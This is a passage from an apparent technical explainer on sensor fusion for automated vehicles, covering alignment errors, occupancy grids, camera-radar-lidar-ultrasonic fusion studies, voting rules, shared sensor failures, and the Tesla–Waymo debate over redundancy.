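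The same two sensors can be redundant for one obstacle and complementary for another. A rear camera and an ultrasonic sensor both detect a parked car in daylight. A chain reflects little sound, so only the camera is likely to detect it, and at night perhaps neither will. Waymo describes its short-range lidars as redundant coverage for its cameras, but they provide that redundancy for a curb only if their field of view extends low enough. A designer should therefore count the sensors that can detect each obstacle at each height, because counting all those that cover an area overstates the redundancy.

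### From separate measurements to one estimate

Fusion software has to do six things, although a neural network may do the last three in one pass:

1. Synchronize the sensors, so that the software knows when each one took its measurement.
2. Calibrate their positions and angles on the vehicle.
3. Convert all the measurements into one coordinate system, usually centered on the vehicle.
4. Match the measurements that come from the same object.
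5. Combine the matched measurements, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.
6. Track the result over time, correcting for the vehicle's own movement.

The first step requires the time of the measurement, which can differ from the time the data arrived. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a radar packet that arrives 30 milliseconds after the measurement. At 110 km/h, the car travels 0.9 meters in that time. They recommend keeping a short history of estimates so the software can insert a late measurement at the right moment and recalculate the estimates that follow.

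### How small alignment errors change height

At 110 km/h, software that treats a 50-millisecond-old measurement as current places a stationary obstacle 1.5 meters too far away. An elevation error of 1° places an object that is 50 meters away 0.87 meters too high or too low.

Timing errors also affect height measurements when the car is pitching. If its front wheels hit a bump and the body tilts at 10° per second, the tilt changes by half a degree in 50 milliseconds. Software that pairs a measurement with a tilt reading from 50 milliseconds earlier or later places an object 50 meters away 44 centimeters too high or too low.

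| Error | A 15 cm object 50 m away appears at | A bridge 5 m up and 50 m away appears at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.15 m | 5 m |
| Elevation 1° too high | 0.87 to 1.02 m | 5.87 m |
| Elevation 1° too low | −0.87 to −0.72 m | 4.13 m |
| 50 ms delay while pitching, too high | 0.44 to 0.59 m | 5.44 m |
| 50 ms delay while pitching, too low | −0.44 to −0.29 m | 4.56 m |

A downward error, like a heavy load in the trunk, may cause the software to discard the small object as ground. It also makes the bridge appear lower. A truck 4 meters tall with a 20-centimeter margin needs 4.2 meters of clearance, so with a 1° error it would brake for a bridge that it clears by a meter. For an ordinary car, with the 2-meter limit used earlier, the same error makes the bridge seem to block the path only beyond 172 meters, so the car has time to correct the mistake as it approaches.

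An upward error makes the small object appear to be above the road. At 50 meters it would still appear low enough to hit the car, but the software may no longer combine the evidence for it. If the radar has the error and the camera doesn't, the radar's detection fills a cell nearly a meter above the road while the camera's fills one at road level, and there may not be enough evidence in either cell to trigger braking. Lidar beams that pass over the real object also go through the upper cell, which adds evidence that this cell is empty.

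Even without pitching, the 1.5-meter distance error matters on a slope. On a 5% climb, the road rises 7.6 centimeters over 1.5 meters. If the software subtracts that rise, the 15-centimeter object seems only about 7 centimeters tall.

Tracking an object as the car approaches can reveal a fixed error in a sensor's vertical angle. With a 1° upward error, an object on the road appears 87 centimeters up at a distance of 50 meters, but only 40 centimeters up at 23 meters. A stationary object's height doesn't change, so the software can use this drift to estimate the error. Gammelli and colleagues suggest treating the sensor's misalignment as another unknown for the software to estimate while the car is moving. But a slope ahead can produce a similar pattern, so the correction should change slowly and draw on many objects.

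### Matching and averaging

Before combining two measurements, the software has to decide whether they came from the same object. A common test divides the difference between them by the spread that their errors would normally produce:

```
normalized difference = |z₁ − z₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)
```

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are the two measurements and *σ₁* and *σ₂* their typical errors. If the result is above a limit, for example 3, the software treats them as separate objects. Otherwise it can combine them into a weighted average:

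```
combined = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
```

This can fail when a car is stopped under a bridge. The camera might measure the car's height as 0.7 meters, while the radar picks up mainly the bridge and reports 5 meters. If each height has an uncertainty of 0.5 meters, the normalized difference is 6.1, and the software correctly keeps two objects. With an uncertainty of 2 meters, the normalized difference is only 1.5, so the software merges them into one object 2.85 meters up, and the automated car drives on as if it could pass underneath.

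The result also depends on whether the uncertainty reported for each sensor is correct. If the radar's height measurement is uncertain by 3 meters and the camera's by 0.5 meters, the software still merges the two measurements, but their average is 0.8 meters and the car brakes. Software that matches stationary objects should also be able to keep two objects separate when they are in the same direction at different heights, even if a single object would explain the data almost as well.

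### Object lists, features or raw signals

Designers also have to choose how much processing each sensor does before fusion. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, write the options as the same three operations in different orders. With *D₁* and *D₂* as the data from two sensors, *E* extracts features, *G* merges and *H* produces the output, such as a list of objects:

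```
raw signals:    H( E( G(D₁, D₂) ) )
features:       H( G( E(D₁), E(D₂) ) )
object lists:   G( H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)) )
```

Features are the numbers that a neural network calculates before its final output. They can represent edges, textures or the arrangement of nearby points before the network has detected an object.

| What the software combines | What it preserves | What it discards | Main cost |
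|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Weak echoes and fine detail | Little before fusion | Large data streams, precise timing and calibration, dependence on one sensor model |
| Learned features | Patterns too weak to count as objects | Detail that the networks didn't learn to keep | Joint training data, retraining when a sensor changes |
| Object lists | Position, size, speed and type of each reported object | Everything below each sensor's reporting threshold | Matching errors, obstacles lost before fusion |

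Object lists contain far less data than raw measurements. A list of 50 objects with 12 numbers each has 600 values, while one raw frame in the K-Radar dataset has about 65 million. A system that combines lists is also easier to build and maintain. Liu, Zhang and Shen (2025) point out in *Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* that a manufacturer can add another sensor without major changes to the rest of the system. For some automotive sensors, combining lists is the only option, because they process their data internally and output only objects. The paper gives Mobileye's vision systems and Continental's radars as examples.

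Combining lists can miss a low obstacle, however, because each sensor discards faint measurements before the lists are combined. Suppose each sensor reports an object only if its measurement is at least 20 times as likely with an obstacle there as without one. A short bollard produces a faint radar echo, for which this ratio is 6, and a low-contrast patch in the camera image, for which it is 8. Neither sensor reports the bollard, so it is missing from the combined list too. If the software had received the faint measurements, it could have multiplied the ratios to get 48, well above the threshold, assuming that the two sensors' errors are independent.

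*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes the same limit for vehicles that exchange object lists. An empty list is also ambiguous, because the sensor may have checked the area and found nothing, or it may have been unable to see it. A designer who has to use lists should at least ask the supplier to include low-confidence objects and a map of what the sensor could see.

Combining features avoids the hard threshold but can still lose small objects. The camera-and-radar network in *4DRC-OCC* (Ninfa, Palffy and Caesar, 2026) shrinks each 2.4-megapixel image to 704 by 256 pixels and describes each block of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 numbers. The camera has a 64° view, so each block is about 1.5° wide, or 58 centimeters at 23 meters. A 15-centimeter object at that distance is only about 4 pixels high. The 256 numbers could still describe it, but only if training rewarded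 the network for finding such objects.

Networks that combine features or raw signals can also come to depend on every input. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes that late fusion, which combines finished results, can keep working with a single sensor. Liu, Zhang and Shen tested a compromise that feeds object lists into a camera network at an early stage. Adding the lists raised the network's mean average precision from 41% to 55%. When they removed the lists, the score fell to 30%, below the original camera network's 41%.

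No public dataset provided real object lists, so they also made the lists from the correct answers, adding errors and leaving out up to 20% of the objects. The lists therefore still contained many objects that a real sensor might have missed, so the 14-point gain is optimistic.

### One occupancy-grid cell, step by step

Like the occupancy networks described earlier, an occupancy grid can combine weak evidence without naming the object. The method dates from the late 1980s. Elfes (2013), in *Occupancy Grids*, describes how to update each cell with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to write in terms of odds:

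```
odds = p / (1 − p)

new odds = old odds × (chance of this measurement if the cell is occupied)
                    / (chance of this measurement if the cell is empty)
```

Suppose a flat grid behind a car has cells 10 centimeters wide, and one of them contains the nearest part of a curb. Before any measurement, the software assumes a 20% chance that the cell is occupied. An ultrasonic sensor then receives an echo from 1.5 meters away, the distance to the cell, and the camera detects an obstacle there. The likelihoods in this table are invented, and a real system would need to measure them for each kind of obstacle.

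| Step | Chance if occupied | Chance if empty | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Ultrasonic echo at 1.5 m | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Camera detection | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 3.5 | 78% |

The ultrasonic evidence is weak because the echo could have come from anywhere on an arc. For a 120° beam, the arc is 3.1 meters long and passes through about 31 cells, and the occupancy probability of each rises to 33%. The camera identifies the right cell. It misses 30% of occupied cells and detects nothing in 90% of empty ones, so the probability for a cell on the arc without a camera detection falls to 14%.

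Dividing the grid into layers makes the echo even less informative. With a vertical beam angle of 60°, the arc becomes a curved surface of up to 4.7 square meters, or about 470 cells. The camera then has to supply nearly all the information about height.

The result also depends on the prior. Elfes uses 50% when nothing is known about a cell, which would raise the result from 78% to 93%. Elfes's shortcut for merging two finished maps also assumes a 50% prior. If two suppliers' maps both start from 20%, the shortcut counts that prior twice and gives only 47% for the curb.

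### When the evidence isn't independent

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the sensors' errors are independent given whether the cell is occupied. A crack in the asphalt could break that assumption by producing both a false echo and a dark line in the image. Suppose the camera reports an obstacle in 10% of empty cells overall, but in 25% of those where the ultrasonic sensor receives a false echo. The camera's ratio is then 2.8 instead of 7, and the correct probability is 58%.

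Repeated measurements cause a more common error. If the car is standing still and the software counts ten identical echoes as independent evidence, the ultrasonic sensor alone raises the estimated probability of an obstacle in the cell from 20% to 99.6%. A crack would also return identical echoes, so the software should give a new echo full weight only when the car has moved enough to change the sensor's view.

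The basic method also treats neighboring cells as independent. This keeps the calculation manageable, because a grid of *m* by *m* cells has 2 to the power of *m*² possible combinations of occupied and empty cells. According to *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020), however, the assumption produces conflicting maps with wide-beam sensors such as sonar. An echo shows that something on the arc reflected the sound, but the basic method makes every cell on the arc somewhat more likely to be occupied. *Bayesian Learning of Occupancy Grids* (Robbiano, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents a version without this assumption and reports fewer missed detections and false alarms than the standard method, with fewer observations.

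A missing echo can cause worse errors than an ambiguous one. *Robotic Mapping with Polygonal Random Fields* (2012) shows a sonar map that lacks several walls because the software treated missing echoes as a sign of free space.

The same can happen to the curb as the car backs toward it. With the likelihoods in the table, a missing echo multiplies the odds by 0.57 and a missing camera detection by 0.33. Once the curb is out of both sensors' view, one update lowers its probability from 78% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 11%. The grid would then show free space just before the wheel hits the curb.

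To prevent this, the software should leave a cell unchanged when the coverage drawing for the relevant height shows that a sensor can't see it. The software can't apply these drawings properly with a flat grid, because a sensor may see the space 50 centimeters above a cell but not the curb at the bottom of it.

### A fisheye camera with ultrasonic sensors

The most relevant experiment for parking is in *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion*, by researchers at Valeo, the University of Limerick and the Indian Statistical Institute. They used only the rear six of the car's twelve ultrasonic sensors, because those cover the rear fisheye camera's field of view.

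In each measurement step, the car recorded eight echo signals. Some came back to the sensor that had sent the pulse, and others reached a neighboring sensor. The researchers turned these signals into an image of the ground seen from above:

1. They laid out a grid of 1-centimeter cells that extended 6 meters behind the camera and 6 meters to each side, at road level.
2. For each cell and each signal, they added the distance from the sending sensor to the cell and the distance from the cell to the receiving sensor.
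3. They looked up how strong the echo was at that total distance, and reduced it for cells far from the sensors' center lines.
4. They added up the values from all eight signals.

Each echo appears as an arc in this image, and the arcs from a real object cross at its position. The image doesn't include height, so it misplaces raised edges just as a single echo does. With a sensor mounted half a meter above the ground, a dock edge 1.2 meters high and 1 meter away appears about 22 centimeters too far away.

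The camera took 30 images a second, while the ultrasonic data arrived at irregular intervals of 34 to 85 milliseconds. The researchers therefore used some ultrasonic maps for more than one image, and could use the car's motion data to correct for its movement in between. At 8 km/h, the highest speed they tested, the car travels 19 centimeters in 85 milliseconds.

One network extracted features from the fisheye image and converted them to a top view using the camera's calibration. A second network processed the ultrasonic image. A further step compensated for misalignment between the sensors by adjusting the area over which the ultrasonic network gathered information at each point. The software then combined the two sets of features and labeled each cell.

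The dataset had 15,928 frames from 35 scenes. The researchers set aside eight whole scenes for testing, which keeps nearly identical echoes from appearing in both the training and test data.

| Input | Share of obstacle area found | Share of marked area that was correct | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 52% | 57% | 1.84 m |
| Ultrasonic only | Not measured | Not measured | 1.03 m |
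| Both | 94% | 95% | 0.20 m |

Combining the sensors helped most where the camera failed completely. The camera network found none of the bicycles or round pillars in the test scenes, while the combined network found 90% of the bicycle area and 86% of the round pillar area. For square pillars and cars, the camera network alone found at least as much as the combined network.

In the researchers' comparison of network designs, simply joining the two sets of features gave an average position error of 1.00 meter. Adding the alignment step reduced the error to 0.22 meters.

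The comparison with the single sensors is not quite fair. When the camera network missed an obstacle, the researchers counted the farthest point in the camera's range as its position, which inflates the 1.84-meter figure. The camera network found no bicycles at all, so it probably also had too little training data, with only 24 scenes. The ultrasonic network predicted only the center of each obstacle, so its result isn't directly comparable either.

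The result is good evidence that ultrasonic sensors can fill gaps left by a weak camera network, but the tests didn't include curbs, chains or dock edges.

### Adding imaging radar or lidar

According to Wu and colleagues, the largest share of recent fusion research on imaging radar combines it with cameras. Most of these camera-radar networks combine features in a top view, which gives both sensors a common grid and suits path planning because cars drive on a surface.

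A top view can lose height information in several ways. Some networks keep only the strongest radar value in each vertical column. Others combine all the radar points in a column, including their heights, into one description. This keeps some height information, but a stopped car and the bridge above it share a description, which the network has to learn to distinguish from that of a bridge with nothing underneath.

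| Method | Sensors | What happens to height |
|---|---|---|
| *Fisheye Camera and Ultrasonic Sensor Fusion* | Camera, ultrasonic | Places every echo at road level and outputs a flat map |
| *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* | Radar, with camera-based training | Keeps the strongest of 37 elevation steps |
| *SFGFusion* | Camera, imaging radar | Detects objects from top-view features |
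| *CVFusion* | Camera, imaging radar | Combines in a top view, then returns to the radar points and images |
| *4DRC-OCC* | Camera, imaging radar | Outputs stacked cells, but copies the radar features to every layer |

*SFGFusion* (2025) estimates the shape of object surfaces to fill in sparse radar data, but its final detection step works on the top view. *CVFusion* (2025) recovers some of what the top view loses. Its first stage proposes possible objects, and its second checks each one against the original radar points and camera images. That could help separate a car from a bridge, but only if the first stage proposed the car.

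Ninfa and colleagues' network outputs a three-dimensional grid with cells 40 centimeters high. They trained it on about 30,000 automatically labeled frames and scored the overlap between the predicted and actual occupied cells:

| Input | Overlap, occupied cells |
|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.5% |
| Radar only | 39.1% |
| Camera and radar without elevation | 41.0% to 42.7% |
| Camera and radar with elevation | 42.3% to 42.8% |
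| The same, with radar distances added to the image | 43.8% to 44.7% |

Combining the sensors clearly helped, but the radar's elevation data added little. In the version that started from a pretrained camera network, it raised the overlap by only 0.1 points. Elevation data helped more when the network also had to identify what filled each cell, raising the score for that task from 14.2% to 15.8%.

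The effect may be small because the network flattens the radar data into a top view and then repeats the same features at every height, so the precise elevation of each point is unlikely to affect the result. The measure also obscures performance on small obstacles. Buildings and other structures, road surface and vegetation make up 87% of the labeled cells, while road barriers make up 0.03%. No combined version scored above 0.7% on road barriers.

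*ZFusion* (2025) warns against using radar to train a camera network to estimate distance. Radar can detect objects behind an obstruction, so the distance it measures may belong to something the camera can't see. Ninfa and colleagues improved their results by adding radar distances to the image. The two findings are compatible because Ninfa's network receives the radar distances as an input, which it can learn to ignore, and is trained on correct distances from lidar.

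Combining lidar with imaging radar avoids estimating distance from images. Wu and colleagues describe L4DR, which filters noise from the radar data and then adjusts how much each sensor contributes, because bad weather affects lidar and radar differently. This could help detect a truck or a pedestrian in fog. A curb, however, may return no usable radar echo, and relying less on the lidar would then make the curb harder to detect.

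Combining several frames can also strengthen weak evidence. *M³Detection* (2025) combines camera and radar features over time because a single frame shows only part of the scene. A low object may return a radar echo in one frame and none in the next, so combining frames could help more with debris than with large vehicles, but only if the network keeps the faint echo from the first frame.

Training data limit all of these methods. *Depth-aware Fusion Method based on Image and 4D Radar Spectrum* (2025) notes that several widely used radar datasets, including nuScenes, have no elevation measurements, and that most newer datasets with elevation contain only the points that passed a detection threshold. A network can't learn height from radar data without elevation, and the thresholded data leave out the faint echoes that low obstacles produce. To cover low obstacles, a developer will probably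 need to record raw data from the vehicle's own sensors and label curbs, chains and dock edges at their true heights.

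## Handling disagreement and shared failures

Suppose a radar reports an obstacle 60 meters ahead, but the camera shows clear road. The radar may have picked up a steel plate, or the camera may have missed a gray trailer at dusk. The software needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. It also has to guard against the more dangerous case in which both sensors miss the trailer, because their readings then agree and there is no sign of an error.

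### Braking if either sensor reports, or only if both do

The simplest rules are to brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, or only if both do. If each sensor misses a share *m* of obstacles and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of clear encounters, and their errors are independent:

```
either:   misses = m²               false alarms = 1 − (1 − f)²
both:     misses = 1 − (1 − m)²     false alarms = f²
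```

The table uses a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The last row adds a third sensor with the same error rates.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either reports | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both report | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| Brake if two of three report | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

Neither rule gives acceptable results at Level 4. Clear encounters are far more common than real obstacles. If a car has 10,000 clear encounters for every obstacle in its path, the "either" rule makes it brake unnecessarily 20 times per obstacle. The "both" rule nearly eliminates phantom braking, but the car fails to brake for one obstacle in 50.

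The two-out-of-three rule seems to work best only when all three sensors can detect the obstacle. If a curb returns no usable radar echo, the camera and the lidar must both report it, and the miss rate goes back to 1.99%. For obstacles near the ground and close to the car, the software should therefore count only the votes of sensors that have detected such obstacles in tests.

### Weighting the sensors by conditions

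A fixed vote also ignores how well each sensor works at that moment. The odds calculation for an occupancy grid can take this into account. With the error rates above, a radar detection multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 990 (0.99 divided by 0.001), and a camera that detects nothing multiplies them by 0.01. Together, these readings raise the chance of an obstacle from 1% to 9%. At dusk, the camera might miss 30% of obstacles instead of 1%. Its failure to detect anything is then much weaker evidence against an obstacle, and the same two readings raise the chance from 1% to 75%.

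To handle disagreement between sensors, the software needs measured miss rates. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labeled objects. Among traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks. Lidar had a larger advantage behind the car than in front, possibly because the rear camera's wider lens gave it fewer pixels per degree.

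The researchers turned such results into a map of how reliable each sensor is at each distance, direction and density of lidar points. Adding the map to four existing fusion networks raised their mean average precision (mAP) by 0.1 to 1.3 points. A random map lowered mAP slightly, so the gains depended on the measured pattern. The map doesn't include light or weather, so a developer would have to measure the 30% figure for dusk separately.

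When sensors disagree, their confidence is a poor guide to which one is right. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that disagreement shows something is wrong but not always which sensor is at fault, and that a sensor under attack can remain highly confident in a wrong result. The paper suggests using earlier measurements as extra evidence, since a real stationary obstacle should stay in one place as the car approaches.

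Gentle braking gives the software time to collect that evidence, both in town and on the highway. For example, a car might be traveling at 50 km/h when its radar reports an object 60 meters ahead. If it starts braking at 1.5 m/s², it still has 1.6 seconds left to decide when the object is 30 meters away, compared with only half a second if it had stayed at 50 km/h.

### The dispute between Tesla and Waymo

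Tesla avoids conflicts between sensor types by using only cameras. In an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025), Musk wrote that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor takes precedence when their readings conflict with the cameras'. He said this ambiguity was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

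The highway claim was wrong. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with employees behind the wheel. Waymo has since added a growing network of freeways to its driverless operations.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that each type of sensor contributes something the others can't. Lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that while training its models Waymo found visibility was far better with all three than with any of them removed. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) that more sensors add complexity.

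Waymo doesn't say which sensor takes priority when they disagree. It describes a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that risks a collision. But if that system uses the same list of obstacles as the planner, it can't reject a path through a chain that is missing from the list.

The arithmetic supports part of Musk's argument. A second sensor doubles the false alarms under the "either" rule and nearly doubles the misses under the "both" rule. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a network with three decoders, which turn features into detected objects. One used the camera, one the lidar and one both. When the software chose the most confident result, mAP was 33.4%, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary fusion network, because the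 decoders' confidence scores weren't on the same scale. The researchers fixed this in software by training a component to choose the decoder based on the quality of the data, which raised mAP to 71.2%.

If a camera misses 1% of obstacles, it will still miss them after the second sensor is removed, and there will be no other sensor to check it against. On the dataset that Cao and colleagues used, the camera-only detector scored 55.0%, the lidar-only detector 65.5%, and the four fusion networks 67.3% to 72.1%. Simulated bad weather makes the difference larger, as these results collected by Park and colleagues show.

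| Best score (mAP) | Fog | Snow | Sun glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 32.8% | 5.7% | 41.7% |
| Lidar only | 43.8% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| Camera and lidar | 67.9% | 63.5% | 65.2% |

These experiments favor Waymo's side, but they didn't test Tesla's system. The camera networks are research models, some of them several years old, and the score depends on accurate distances, which lidar measures directly.

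Evidence from the road is weaker. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report in which former employees, safety officials and others described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar in 2021, but it gives no crash rates. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's system can't be compared statistically with another because the companies have no comparable safety metrics.

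### Failures that sensors share

All the voting arithmetic so far assumes independent errors. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption because one event defeats several sensors at once. If *c* is the share of each channel's misses that have a common cause, two channels with the same miss rate *m* both miss an obstacle at this rate:

```
joint misses ≈ c·m + (1 − c)²·m²
```

If two channels each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle 1 time in a million. If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, the joint rate rises to about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times as high. Adding a third channel with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared cause makes it miss the same obstacles.

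| Common cause | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, fog or spray | Weakens camera and lidar together | Radar, lower speed, waiting for better weather |
| Mud or ice | Covers sensors that are side by side | Different positions, separate cleaning nozzles |
| Shared mount | A knock tilts both sensors, which then agree on the wrong height | Separate mounts, checks against the road surface |
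| Shared clock | Both measurements appear newer than they are | A second time source |
| Shared computer or power supply | Both outputs stop or freeze | A second computer with its own power |
| Shared training data | Neither network has learned to detect a chain | Different data, or a geometric check that doesn't need to recognize the object |

Comparing sensors with each other doesn't reveal most shared failures. If two sensors share a bent bracket, their readings can be wrong but still match, and the software may then assign them higher confidence.

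Radar is the best protection against bad weather, but a single storm can impair radar, lidar and cameras at the same time. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) describes radar as resilient in conditions that degrade cameras and lidar. However, *RAF* (2026) warns that both lidar and imaging radar can return few or no points from an object in bad weather, while rain or snow on the lens hides parts of the camera image.

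Sensors that share no components can also fail together, because some obstacles are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose two sensors each miss 0.1% of easy obstacles and 9.1% of hard ones, and one obstacle in ten is hard. Each sensor then misses 1% of obstacles overall. Even if their errors are independent for any given obstacle, they both miss the same obstacle about 0.083% of the time, roughly eight times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Chains and low bollards are probably among the hard obstacles.

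The measurements by Cao and colleagues show this pattern. The fourth column of this table is the product of the two miss rates, and the last column is the share of objects that both detectors missed.

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Cars, all distances | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
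| Traffic cones, all distances | 53.0% | 55.5% | 29.4% | 38.7% |

The high miss rates don't show how often a car would hit something, because the study also counted an object as missed when the detected outline overlapped the labeled one too little. For a cone, a small position error is enough to cause this. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful. In every row, the two detectors missed the same object more often than they would have if their misses were independent, and for cars nearly twice as often.

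### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye's design has two channels that are meant to be independent. One uses only cameras, the other uses radar and lidar, and each builds its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss rates.

If the channels fail independently, the system needs much less testing. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, while a system that fuses the sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions of hours for each software update. Two independent channels that each have one critical miss in 10,000 hours would both miss at once only once in 100 million hours.

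The saving depends on the channels failing independently. If they share 5% of their misses, the combined miss rate is about one in 200,000 hours, 500 times the target. Testing each channel separately can't reveal this overlap, because it appears only when both channels face the same obstacle. Different sensor types probably reduce the overlap, but the results from Cao and colleagues show that using cameras in one channel and lidar in the other doesn't eliminate it.

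Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that the car brakes if either channel reports an obstacle, so false alarms from both channels add up. A channel contributes little if it can barely detect the obstacle. If radar and lidar together miss half of all chains, adding them only halves the camera channel's miss rate. Separate channels can also lose weak evidence, such as the signals from the short bollard that were too faint for either sensor to report alone.

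Mobileye also claims that its vehicle can keep driving safely if one channel fails, while a vehicle that fuses its sensors early must stop immediately. Whether an early-fusion vehicle must stop depends on how its developers trained the system.

### Removing a sensor from a fusion network

Several recent studies switched off one sensor in a trained fusion network and measured how much performance dropped. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) did this with BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar network. They then trained a modified network on three versions of every scene: one with both sensors, one with lidar only and one with the camera only. Park and colleagues removed the camera input from a third of their training examples and the lidar input from another third. The table also includes two other networks they tested.

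| Network | Both sensors | No camera | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.4% | 1.1% |
| Essl and colleagues, trained with missing sensors | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.0% |
| SparseFusion | 71.0% | 59.7% | 0.0% |
| CMT, trained with missing sensors | 70.3% | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Park and colleagues, trained with missing sensors | 71.2% | 63.6% | 42.5% |

The ordinary networks detected almost nothing without lidar, even though their cameras still worked. Training with missing sensors recovered much of the loss and didn't lower the score when both sensors worked. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also removed sensors at random during training, kept 85% of its normal score without cameras and 67% without lidar.

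But even the best result without lidar, 42.5%, is well below the 55.0% that Cao and colleagues measured for a network designed for cameras alone. The comparison is rough because the test setups differ, but it suggests that a separate camera network may be a better backup than a fusion network missing its lidar input.

Bad data from a sensor is harder to handle than no data. Essl and colleagues also simulated fog in the camera images and measured the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. In the thickest fog, BEVFusion's score fell from 0.70 to 0.35, and the version trained with missing sensors scored only slightly higher, at 0.36. When the researchers severely misaligned the two sensors, the two versions scored 0.42 and 0.44, respectively.

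The network by Park and colleagues has a similar weakness. It sent 92% of its object candidates to the camera decoder when the lidar was off, but in simulated fog and snow it kept using both sensors for at least 95% of them. It had learned to recognize missing data, but degraded data may look too much like good data for it to tell them apart.

Adding radar doesn't fully make up for a damaged lidar either. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) tested a network that uses cameras, lidar and imaging radar and gives more weight to whichever sensors seem reliable in each part of the scene. Its score on sedans fell from 79.3% to 77.6% with a damaged camera, but to 58.9% with a damaged lidar. The damaged camera may have made little difference because the network hardly used it, since the camera alone scored only 14.8%.

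Short interruptions can affect every sensor at the same moment. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) dropped camera and lidar data at random, each 30% of the time, so both were missing 9% of the time. BEVFusion's score fell from 68.7% to 43.3%. Adding a memory that predicts the missing data from the last six frames raised BEVFusion's score to 50.6% and CMT's from 42.9% to 58.8%. Such a memory can briefly keep track of a dock edge, but it can't detect a child who steps out during the interruption.

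These benchmarks cover only the failures their designers thought of. *SARFusion* (2026) criticizes many robust fusion methods for focusing on predefined kinds of corruption, and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) leaves combinations of corruptions to future work. Yet a winter storm can bring fog, a dirty lens and a partly frozen lidar window at the same time. The benchmark scores, like most detection scores, also come mainly from cars and pedestrians, so a buyer should ask for the same tests on low and overhanging obstacles.

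### Detecting a blocked sensor and stopping safely

A blocked sensor is dangerous mainly when the software doesn't detect the blockage. In the first example, the "either" rule missed 0.01% of obstacles. If mud blocks the camera for 1% of the driving time and the software treats the lack of camera detections as evidence of clear road, the miss rate doubles to 0.02%.

The software can look for signs that a sensor is blocked:

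- A patch of the camera image stays the same or stays blurred while the car moves.
- The lidar stops receiving returns from the road surface in some directions, or receives strong returns from its own window.
- The radar loses the weak background echoes that it normally picks up from the road and guard rails.
- One sensor repeatedly fails to detect large objects that its neighbors detect.

When the scene is empty, data from a clean, working sensor can look like data from a blocked or faulty one. A lidar may receive few returns from a wet road, and a camera facing a plain garage wall records little change. A frozen image is also harder to detect while the car is parked, because the view isn't expected to change with the car's motion. Before leaving a depot, the car could compare its current view with a stored view of the depot, or check that each sensor can detect a known target on the wall.

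When the software finds a blocked sensor, it should treat the area that sensor covers as unknown and start cleaning the sensor. Waymo says it takes preventive measures to keep each sensor clear, because its vehicles spend long periods outdoors with nobody to wipe the sensors. If cleaning fails, the vehicle should slow down and park at the next safe place, like the imaginary shuttle that lost its roof lidar.

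Stopping immediately is sometimes worse, because a car stationary in a highway lane is itself an obstacle and stopping takes time. A car going 110 km/h needs 13 seconds and 195 meters to stop at a comfortable 2.4 m/s², and 5 seconds and 78 meters even at 6 m/s². If one fault disables all the main sensors, the car would travel that distance without sensing the road. A Level 4 vehicle therefore needs at least one forward sensor, a computer and a brake control that share no power supply or data connection with the main system.

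### Testing for faults and proving a low miss rate

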